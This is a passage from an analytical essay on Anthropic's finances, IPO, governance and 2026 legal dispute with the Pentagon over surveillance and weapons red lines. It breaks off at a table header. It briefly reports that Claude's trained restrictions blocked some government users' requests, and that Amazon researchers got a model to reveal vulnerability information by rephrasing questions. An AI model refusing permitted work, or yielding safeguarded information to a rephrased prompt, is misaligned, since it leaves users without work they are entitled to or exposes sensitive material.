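Data centers can put a lab in the same position. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reported that by the end of June Anthropic had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. Some of its power and data center agreements run for 20 years and require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. One 20-year lease is for about 401 megawatts at a site in Hawesville, Kentucky, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A lab with obligations like these can't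 plausibly threaten to move to another country.

Anthropic owns very little of this. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and landlords, chip lessors and cloud companies paid for most of the rest. They would lose a great deal if Anthropic couldn't pay its rent, which gives it powerful allies against a government that wants to ruin it. But these allies only need Anthropic to stay solvent, and most would probably be happy with a settlement that dropped both of its red lines. Many also have federal business of their own, which gives a government a way to press Anthropic through them.

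Vernon's argument also works less well for companies whose technology keeps changing. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries*, found that manufacturers, unlike mining companies, did not steadily lose power to their host countries. A mine produces the same copper every year, while a manufacturer can keep introducing products the country can't yet make. Anthropic's leases resemble a mine, but its models are more like a manufacturer's products because new ones keep replacing the old. Parts of the US government wanted Mythos even while the Pentagon was removing older versions of Claude.

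### Why firms that face unions keep less cash

The best statistical evidence that money can weaken a bargainer comes from wage negotiations. A union that sees an employer's large bank balance can ask for some of the money, so the employer has a reason to hold less cash.

In *Capital Structure as a Strategic Variable* (2010), Matsa tested whether American companies borrow for this reason. He compared companies by how many of their workers had union contracts, and studied what happened after states changed their labor laws. Some laws stopped unions from collecting fees from every worker they represented, and others affected whether strikers could claim unemployment benefits. Companies that faced stronger unions had more debt, and companies borrowed less after their states weakened the unions. The state laws make this evidence fairly persuasive because an individual company doesn't choose when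 its state changes the law.

Klasa, Maxwell and Ortiz-Molina (2009), in *The Strategic Use of Corporate Cash Holdings in Collective Bargaining with Labor Unions*, looked at cash instead of debt and found that companies in more unionized industries held less cash. This comparison is weaker, since a steelmaker differs from a software company in many ways besides its unions. But they also found that strikes became more likely when unionized companies built up more cash, which is harder to explain by differences between industries.

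Companies sometimes borrow less when their workers gain bargaining power. Simintzi, Vig and Volpin (2015), in *Labor Protection and Leverage*, studied countries that, between 1985 and 2007, made it harder to dismiss employees. Companies there reduced their ratio of debt to assets by about 1.9 percentage points. A company that can't cut its wage bill in a bad year can't safely owe much to lenders as well, and the same is true of a lab committed to long leases.

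These results don't transfer directly to red lines. A union wants the employer's money, so having more cash weakens the employer's bargaining position. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change a contract, and having more cash makes a firm better able to refuse that kind of demand.

Suppose a firm has $10 billion, and a union can usually get 40% of whatever the firm has left after paying its lenders. With no debt, the firm gives the union $4 billion. If it owes lenders $6 billion, the union gets 40% of the remaining $4 billion, or $1.6 billion, so the debt saves the firm $2.4 billion in wages. Now suppose a government asks the same firm to drop a red line, and refusing costs $2 billion a year. The firm can refuse for five years without the debt, but only two years with it.

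| | The other side wants money | The other side wants the firm to act |
|---|---|---|
| More cash | Raises the demand | Lets the firm refuse for longer |
| More debt and fixed bills | Lowers the demand | Makes the firm run out sooner |

The union studies therefore support Schelling's remark that wealth can be a handicap, but only for demands that a firm can meet with money. They don't show that Anthropic would have been safer with less cash when facing a demand like the Pentagon's, but they do suggest that it should be careful about offering money to settle. The donation to Trump Accounts that Axios suggested would have made a dispute about surveillance and weapons partly about price, and a company with $131 billion in the bank would have found it hard to argue that it couldn't afford to pay.

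### What Anthropic has and what it owes

Most of Anthropic's reported loss for the first nine months of 2026 was an accounting charge that used no cash, so the loss is a poor guide to how long its money will last. The net loss was $104 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and the charge made up $94 billion of it. Anthropic had financing agreements that investors could convert into shares, and as the company became more valuable, it had to record the increase as a loss. If it were losing cash at the rate of the full reported loss, its money would last about 11 months.

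Anthropic's operating results are a better guide. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than renting years ahead, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

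At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

Anthropic's spending commitments have grown even faster than its revenue. Many reports in October put them at about $800 billion. By 10 November the figure was $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion within 12 months of the end of September, a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest between 2031 and 2045.

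Anthropic can't easily get out of most of these bills. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which uses a narrower count, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's $671.5 billion in computing contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. The non-cancellable amount includes minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic can leave those three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them, and it can drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

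The easiest contract to leave is Anthropic's agreement to rent computers from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, which either company can end with 90 days' notice. Leaving it in a crisis would save Anthropic $15 billion a year. But the contract is also the least secure, because SpaceX, which owns a competing lab, can end it and take the computers away.

Customers have made no comparable promises to Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. It also reported that many of them can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

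### Runway with and without the commitments

By the usual definition, Anthropic's runway is unlimited. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 15% for that quarter, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charge. Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year and, excluding those two costs, spends about $58 billion, of which $39 billion is for computing and infrastructure.

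The commitments change the answer because they replace that $39 billion with a much larger bill. Anthropic owes about $71 billion in the first year, an average of $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030, and an average of about $30 billion a year after that.

Anthropic also has more cash than it did in September. It went public on 19 November in an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated two days earlier, the company planned to sell about 97% of the shares and existing shareholders the rest. If that proportion held, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees and now has roughly $211 billion.

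The table shows how long $211 billion would last from October 2026 if revenue stopped growing, other costs stayed at $18 billion a year, and Anthropic borrowed nothing.

| Yearly revenue | Spending stays at its current rate | Anthropic pays every commitment | Anthropic cancels a third of its commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (no change) | Unlimited | 3.8 years | Past 2030 |
| $54 billion (a fifth lower) | 62 years | 3.2 years | Past 2030 |
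| $34 billion (half as much) | 9 years | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |

The commitments cut Anthropic's runway from unlimited to 3.8 years, even if it loses no customers. This strongly supports the view that money brings new weaknesses. Without the money from the listing, the runway would be 2.6 years.

Yet a standoff that took away $5 billion of revenue a year would shorten the 3.8-year runway by only about three months. Anthropic's survival depends far more on whether its revenue grows. It needs about $135 billion a year, twice what it earns now, to cover its average yearly bills between late 2027 and 2030. A government could therefore put more pressure on Anthropic by making new customers hesitate than by taking away existing ones.

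Revenue is very unlikely to stop growing. It rose 47% in the third quarter, a pace that would double it in about six months. Anthropic expects slower growth, and Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its computing around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If that is true, Anthropic should be able to pay its bills even if growth disappoints, although the forecasts may not have accounted for a hostile government.

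The last column is optimistic because it counts every partly cancellable contract as fully cancellable and assumes that customers would stay after Anthropic gave up a third of its future computers. A lab that cancels computing loses some of its ability to serve customers and train new models. Cancelling might save it from bankruptcy but still leave it well behind its competitors.

A government that had studied these figures would not expect to bankrupt Anthropic soon. But it might reasonably expect the company to worry about its finances in 2028 or 2029, and to give some weight to anything that made lenders or large customers nervous.

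### Who can make Anthropic give in

Investors can push a lab to drop a red line only if its leaders have to listen to them, and Anthropic arranged its listing so that its leaders mostly don't have to.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the public's Class A shares can never have more than 49.9%, however many Anthropic sells. Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

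The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects most of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The four current trustees are a health charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat is vacant. Mowshowitz noted that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees vote with them, and thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A trustee with a background in national security might defend a ban on mass surveillance or see some merit in the Pentagon's position.

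Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The duty to balance these interests makes it harder for shareholders to argue in court that an expensive refusal was illegal. But it doesn't require the directors to refuse anything, and they could defend a concession as a reasonable balance.

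These arrangements leave the founders free to keep a red line or to drop it. Schelling's buyer made his bet with a third party so that he couldn't change his mind alone. Anthropic's founders have made no such bet with their shareholders. A government that can't press the company through its investors can also concentrate its pressure on a handful of people.

### How the other labs are funded

Other leading labs depend on very different people for their money. OpenAI has no public prospectus, but journalists obtained its audited accounts for 2025, which Cape Fear Advisors summarized. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, and paid about half of those costs to Microsoft, which is both an investor and a supplier. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in OpenAI computing contracts, mostly with no published cancellation terms.

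Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, has made more than $100 billion a year in profit since 2024. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX went public in June, and OpenAI will probably follow next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

| Lab | Who funds it | What it owes | Who can overrule its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers, public shareholders, Amazon, Google and Broadcom | $900.9 billion by 2045, mostly for computing | The Trust, through the board; the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |
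| OpenAI | Customers and private investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank | About $730 billion in computing contracts | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the board |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, mainly from advertising | Little separately from Alphabet | Alphabet's management, and its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold most of the votes |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX and its shareholders | Its obligations are part of SpaceX's | Musk, who runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes |

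Google DeepMind has by far the longest runway, since Alphabet's profits could support it indefinitely. But its leaders can't promise to refuse anything that Alphabet wants to accept. A wealthy parent also gives a government more to threaten. For example, the US government could press a lab owned by SpaceX by threatening to cancel rocket launches.

OpenAI looks the most vulnerable on this view. It lost $20.9 billion from operations in 2025, before interest and accounting charges, and it has to keep raising money to meet its contracts. A refusal that worried its investors could cost it much more than a Pentagon contract is worth. OpenAI agreed to a deal with the Pentagon in February, but so did labs with rich parent companies, and all three competitors' models are now on GenAI.mil. Four labs are too few to separate the effect of money from the effect of their leaders' beliefs.

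Anthropic's own history is also a problem for the view. The company refused the Pentagon in a quarter when it lost about $1.7 billion from operations. At the end of 2025 it had about $54.6 billion in minimum purchase commitments and $50.2 billion in leases that had not yet started. Six months later those figures were $265.6 billion and $321.4 billion. Anthropic therefore made its most expensive refusal before it signed most of its current obligations, so the refusal is weak evidence of what it would do now that it has to double its revenue.

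### Whether public shareholders have changed a red line

Public shareholders have not visibly changed either of Anthropic's red lines, but they have had very little time to try. The company had been public for just over two weeks by 5 December, and it has not yet had to explain a disappointing quarter to them.

The months before the listing are a better test. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, and from then on it had a strong commercial reason to settle with the Pentagon, because a settlement would have removed a risk it had to describe to every potential investor. The company warned investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). When the D.C. Circuit ruled against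 Anthropic in late September, a month before it published the prospectus, the company asked for a rehearing instead of giving in.

This counts against the idea that planning to go public makes a lab drop its red lines. But the courts had already removed the most expensive threat, so Anthropic no longer had to choose between its principles and its business. Buyers also evidently didn't insist on a settlement, since they paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had proposed two days before the listing.

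Shareholders with little voting power can still influence a company by selling their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares. SAN suggested that analysts might call Anthropic slow and too cautious if a competitor released a stronger model, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors would value the company less because of its public benefit status. Employees with valuable shares may also be more hesitant to resign in protest, although those who have already sold their shares can afford to leave.

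The prospectus may contain an early sign of such influence. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had tried to sound like a normal company in it, playing down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also read it as ruling out a unilateral slowdown in development. Neither point concerns surveillance or autonomous weapons. But a lab that wants to reassure investors could keep its old red lines and avoid announcing new ones, which outsiders would find much harder to notice than a broken red line.

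## The view that no company can outlast a state, or should

Refusing a state can hurt a lab more than refusing an ordinary customer, because the lab may lose not only the state's money but also its other customers, its suppliers and eventually the legal right to refuse, which it can't buy back with cash. On this view, a government trying to predict whether a lab will keep a red line should ask how far it is prepared to go to make the lab give way.

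The view combines a claim about power with a claim about legitimacy, and a person can accept either without the other. Someone might think that a determined government always wins and regret it, or think that labs can sometimes hold out but should not.

### From lost sales to compulsion

In 2026, US officials used or threatened at least seven measures against Anthropic. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

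| Measure | What it can do to a lab | What happened to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract | Takes away one customer's payments | The Pentagon and other agencies dropped Claude |
| Supply chain risk designation | Takes away military work, including work through contractors | Hegseth used two laws, and one of the designations still stands |
| Ban on all business with military contractors | Takes away other customers and the lab's own suppliers | Hegseth announced it, and Judge Lin blocked it 27 days later |
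| Export controls | Make it illegal to let foreigners use a model | The Commerce Department applied them to two models in June |
| Subpoenas | Force the lab to produce documents and testimony | The Federal Trade Commission sent them to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Defense Production Act order | Forces the lab to supply its product | Hegseth threatened it |
| Criminal penalties | Punish people who disobey a lawful order | Trump threatened them |

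Ending the contract cost Anthropic very little. The agreement allowed for up to $200 million, but the Pentagon paid the company only $2 million in 2025, according to contracting records cited in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026). The State Department's first deal for Claude was worth $19,000.

A designation reaches further, but its scope depends on the statute. Section 3252 covers some of the military's most sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, as Just Security explained. The 2018 act could shut a supplier out of all federal contracts, according to Lawfare. Before Anthropic, the government had publicly used these powers only against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties. The Acronis order covered only contracts with intelligence agencies, Duffy notes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With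 the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

A supply chain risk designation does not affect most of a lab's commercial business. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers in the San Francisco case conceded that, under § 3252, contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also conceded that contractors could use it under a general license to write software for a military system, although the Pentagon could forbid that separately.

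Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors was much more dangerous. It was a secondary boycott, in which one side of a dispute pressures third parties to stop dealing with the other. Amazon and Google work for the military and also supply Anthropic with computing. A lab can live on its savings while it looks for new customers, but if nobody would rent it computers, Anthropic could not have run Claude even with billions in the bank. A runway calculation leaves out this threat.

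Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Bloomberg that such a ban would be "a death blow" to the business. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "attempted corporate murder" and wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes.

Lawyers doubted from the first evening that Hegseth could do this. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, said the law covered only contractors' work for the Pentagon and that courts would quickly throw out anything broader. He added that the administration seemed "willing to try things that are overturned in the courts." The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban, and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it.

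Lin refused, reasoning that the Pentagon could enforce the ban without ever defending it, by quietly giving no new contracts to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. An order with no legal basis can still hurt a lab while its partners fear it, and according to evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, several law firms had already suggested that military contractors reconsider their relationships with the company.

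Media reports summarized by Roytburg traced the June export controls to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The controls led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Amazon's researchers had found they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models would reveal the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for a model that writes secure code.

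The controls halted Anthropic's business in its newest products overnight, even with customers who had no connection to the military. They evidently didn't last in their original form. The UK AI Security Institute later described a test it had run on Mythos 5 in July, and Epoch AI, a research organization, reported the release of a successor to Fable 5 in November. The reported reason for the controls was a security flaw, not either red line. But a lab considering a refusal still has to wonder how sympathetically officials will treat the next flaw found in its models.

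The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas are even weaker evidence of punishment. CBS News reported in October that the commission was investigating possible consumer protection violations at Anthropic and at OpenAI, which had accepted a deal with the Pentagon. But a lab can't escape a subpoena by giving up a customer, and Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

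The Defense Production Act would have changed the dispute most. As a Lawfare discussion noted, the government could have used it to require Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. This would have been easy for models the Pentagon already had, because both bans were only written terms and Anthropic's engineers would not have had to change anything. Requiring the company to train a new model without safeguards would be a much larger demand, and it is less clear that the act allows it.

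Section 103 of the act makes willful disobedience a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large lab, but its chief executive could go to prison. A lab that refuses a valid order has to break the law or stop offering the product. The internet companies Yahoo and Lavabit faced a similar choice over surveillance orders. Trump's threat of criminal consequences was narrower, covering only a failure to help with the phase-out.

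### Whether the state always wins

The day after the blacklisting, the commentator daveshap argued in *Anthropic has played the game, and lost* that Anthropic never had a chance, because the Pentagon had replacements ready and was willing to punish defiance. He wrote that Anthropic "confused having principles with having cards." His argument relied on structural realism, a theory of international relations in which power decides outcomes whatever the parties believe or intend.

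He was right that the Pentagon could replace Claude. But he also predicted that companies like Anthropic would lose market share, and Anthropic's revenue grew so fast that the company went public in a record listing nine months later.

He treats the state as a single actor. Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from its suppliers, but a federal judge stopped him, and in the meantime the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos. A state could surely defeat any company within its borders if its president, legislature and courts all wanted to, so the risk a lab takes by refusing depends heavily on how much they agree.

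### What the courts allow

The rulings on Anthropic's two designations had opposite results, partly because the statutes differ. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The 2018 act's definition uses "any person" instead and adds the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate."

Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that Hegseth had skipped the required steps. He never seriously considered less intrusive measures, and he relied on a four-page risk assessment by Michael instead of one by the Pentagon's intelligence chief. Michael was negotiating with Anthropic at the time and dated his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

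Lin based her finding of retaliation on timing and on what officials said. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without recording any supply chain concern. Hegseth first threatened a designation after the disagreement became public. He announced it the day after Amodei's public refusal, in a post where he attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. Lin concluded that the government would not have taken these measures over the contract terms alone.

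The D.C. Circuit majority saw an ordinary contract dispute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term, not for its views on regulating AI (the opinion is in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case). He also pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes an incident of this kind at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

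CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains how the majority read the statute in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive. The question became "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the statute at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

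Under Lin's reasoning, a lab that refuses a term can lose the contract, but the government can't penalize it further for explaining its refusal in public. This protects a lab that binds itself with a public promise. Henderson's reading of the 2018 act would likewise limit the lab's losses to lost sales, unless the lab acted deceptively. Under the majority's reasoning, a lab that rejects an essential term can lose all its military work, including work through contractors, even if it refuses openly and politely. None of the three endorsed a boycott of the lab's other business.

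The majority's reasoning could also apply to Anthropic's competitors. At the argument in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In Lin's court, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

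Training a red line into a model lets a lab enforce it even on classified networks the lab can't see, but under the decision it also gives the Pentagon a better legal reason to exclude the lab. A red line that exists only in a contract is easier to defend in court but easier for a customer to ignore.

In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also warns in the petition that companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

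The government might have taken its measures against Anthropic even if the company had accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. The government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, and she took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have prevented the measures. If so, the threat of those measures gave Anthropic no reason to give in, because giving in would not have removed it. But Hegseth had told the company on 24 February that accepting would spare it the designation, so the lawyers' argument may reflect what they needed in court more than what he would have done.

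### How litigation turns money into time

A lab that sues doesn't need enough money to outlast a government, only enough to reach a ruling that helps. Suppose a measure costs the lab *d* a year and would last *T* years if no court stopped it. A court rules after *t* years and strikes the measure down with probability *q*. The lab's expected cost, ignoring legal fees, is

*d*[*t* + (1 − *q*)(*T* − *t*)]

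The table applies this to the invented lab from earlier, which loses $6 billion a year in a dispute that could last 34.5 months.

| When a court rules | Chance that it blocks the measure | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 90% | $2.2 billion |
| After 6.5 months | 90% | $4.7 billion |
| After 6.5 months | 50% | $10.3 billion |
| Never | – | $17.3 billion |

When a lab is likely to win quickly in court, refusing costs it about 87% less. With the same cash, a lab that cares only moderately about its red line might refuse if it expected an early injunction but give in if it expected no hearing.

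Anthropic got quick relief from one court but not from another. Lin blocked the measures in her case 17 days after the company sued. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The court sped up the case, but the designation stayed in force for more than five months before the panel upheld it.

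A long runway may even be a disadvantage at this stage. A company that wants an emergency order usually has to show harm that money can't repair later, which is difficult if it is rich and growing. The government's lawyers cited Anthropic's rising revenue as evidence that the designation had not damaged its reputation. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company, but a lab without an injunction could not explain its growth that way.

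Some measures are hard to challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies, so companies are left mainly with constitutional claims. Anthropic first responded to the June controls by sending senior technical staff to Washington to argue its case.

A government that loses in court can also try again under another law. Because Hegseth had used two statutes, Anthropic's victory in San Francisco didn't end its exclusion from military work. Every new measure means another wait for a ruling, which the lab has to pay for.

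### Whether a company should be able to refuse

Hegseth objected to Anthropic's red lines on democratic grounds, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Katsas expressed a similar idea in more judicial language. He wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

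Thayer, who filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, holds a more limited version of this view. He agrees with Lin that judges may review national security claims. He objects only to a company that becomes a critical supplier while keeping control over lawful military uses, not to one that declines the government's business.

The argument is that AI companies are less accountable than governments, because voters can replace a president who uses AI badly but can't replace Amodei. This holds even if Anthropic's two bans are wise. If one lab is allowed to forbid mass surveillance, the owner of another could forbid the military to use its model to defend an ally the owner dislikes, and generals would have to plan around both bans. Runway makes the problem worse, because if money lets a lab outlast an elected government, the richest companies have the most influence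 over military policy.

Officials who sincerely believe this are difficult to bargain with. They would reject even a ban that did not hinder them, because by accepting it they would concede that a company may set one. They are close to the inflexible type in the reputation models. Their belief could help explain why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic at the start of a war in which the Pentagon was using Claude.

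Anthropic's defenders reply that any supplier may decline a sale. Anthropic withheld only its own product and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another, whereas a veto would have stopped the action no matter who carried it out. The Pentagon also already knew about both bans, having accepted them for two years.

Thayer's distinction between declining to sell and selling with conditions still has some merit. The military builds plans around its tools, and it could discover during an operation that a supplier interprets the conditions differently. The D.C. Circuit majority cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an overseas operation. But the evidence before Lin was less alarming. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the use of Claude, the government identified nothing the company had done to stop it, and Amodei confirmed before the blacklisting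 that Anthropic had no objection.

Duffy, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that a supplier's only real means of enforcing a condition is to walk away. OpenAI said it could terminate its own contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But if the government can punish a supplier for leaving, the limits in every lab's contract depend on the government's goodwill. She quotes a senior defense official who told Axios, before the deadline, that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this."

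Another reply is that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date. According to daveshap, who cites Axios, Michael's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data bought from data brokers. Agencies can often buy such data without the warrant they would need to demand it. Legislators who left these purchases unregulated were not thinking of a model that could combine the data into a profile of almost anyone, which was Amodei's point about surveillance law.

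But a gap in the law doesn't give a company the authority to fill it. Duffy thinks Congress, not a company's terms of service, should set the limits on military AI and surveillance. She writes that by the day of the deadline, lawmakers had contributed little more than a letter from four senators asking both sides to keep talking.

But Congress put conditions on the powers Hegseth used. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in "Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War"* argues that the Pentagon's power over supply chain risks "deserves serious respect" but that officials must follow the procedures Congress set. Anthropic sued to have a court enforce those limits, which is different from overruling an elected government by outlasting it.

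Secrecy also weakens the democratic argument, since voters can't punish a misuse of AI they never hear about. It weakens Anthropic's position just as much, because bans the company couldn't monitor protected the public only if the Pentagon chose to obey them.

The objection to a private veto is strongest when the lab is hardest to replace, because a refusal might then stop a military operation, and a single company would be deciding something that voters expect their government to decide. If several other models would do, a refusal is an ordinary decision not to sell, and daveshap argues that it changes nothing because a competitor will step in. Hegseth's complaint was more plausible in February, when the Pentagon relied on Claude for classified work, than in October, when it had stopped using Claude.

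## What the blacklisting cost Anthropic

Ten days after Hegseth announced the designation, three Anthropic executives told a federal court the government's measures could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next full quarter. The executives may still have been right, because their largest estimate assumed the measures would stay in force, and Judge Lin blocked the most damaging one within a month.

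### What the executives predicted

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters summary of the three declarations. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public sector business, expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (yearly income from continuing contracts) from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. He had expected all public sector customers together to bring in more than $500 million a year in 2026, and said that most or all of this could disappear if defense contractors cut ties.

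Much of this money had not arrived yet, but Ramasamy said recurring public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December and January. He projected it would reach several billion dollars within five years.

Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, made the largest estimate. He thought Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon. He wrote that the measures could reduce Anthropic's total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and that the damage would be almost impossible to reverse. He had adjusted this figure for how likely each customer was to interpret the ban in the broadest way, so the loss would be larger if every customer did.

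Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, described deals that had already suffered.

| Customer | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A partner serving the Food and Drug Administration | Switched to a rival's model | More than $100 million in expected sales |
| Several financial institutions | Negotiations disrupted | About $180 million in total |
| An unnamed customer | Contract paused | $15 million |
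| A financial technology company | Contract halved | $5 million |

These come to about $300 million, but $280 million of that was business Anthropic still hoped to win. At a hearing the next day, Anthropic's lawyer Michael Mongan added that a pharmaceutical company had asked to shorten its contract by ten months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. He gave a wider range for the total damage in 2026, from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

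Anthropic had good reason to stress the harm, because it was asking for an emergency order. Mongan used the figures to press for a quick decision, and Lin moved the next hearing from 3 April to 24 March. Anthropic took a calmer tone with customers. Four days before the declarations, Amodei (2026) assured them in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them.

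Both statements could be true. Amodei was describing what the designation legally covered, while Rao was estimating what nervous customers might do. Losing a few very large customers could also cost Anthropic billions of dollars, even if nearly everyone else stayed. Smith reported worried inquiries from more than 100 business customers. Anthropic had more than 300,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), but those with lawyers who follow Pentagon announcements are probably among the largest.

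The named deals are better evidence than the forecast because an executive could be charged with perjury for inventing a canceled contract, while a prediction of "multiple billions" would be hard to prove dishonest. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in August that the government did not dispute that many defense contractors had started looking for ways to stop relying on Anthropic before the injunction. The government also did not dispute that the partner serving the Food and Drug Administration had switched.

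### Revenue after the designation

Hegseth announced the designation about two-thirds of the way through the first quarter of 2026. The quarterly figures below come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by the research firm Sacra. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full-year total minus the total for the first nine months.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth from the previous quarter |
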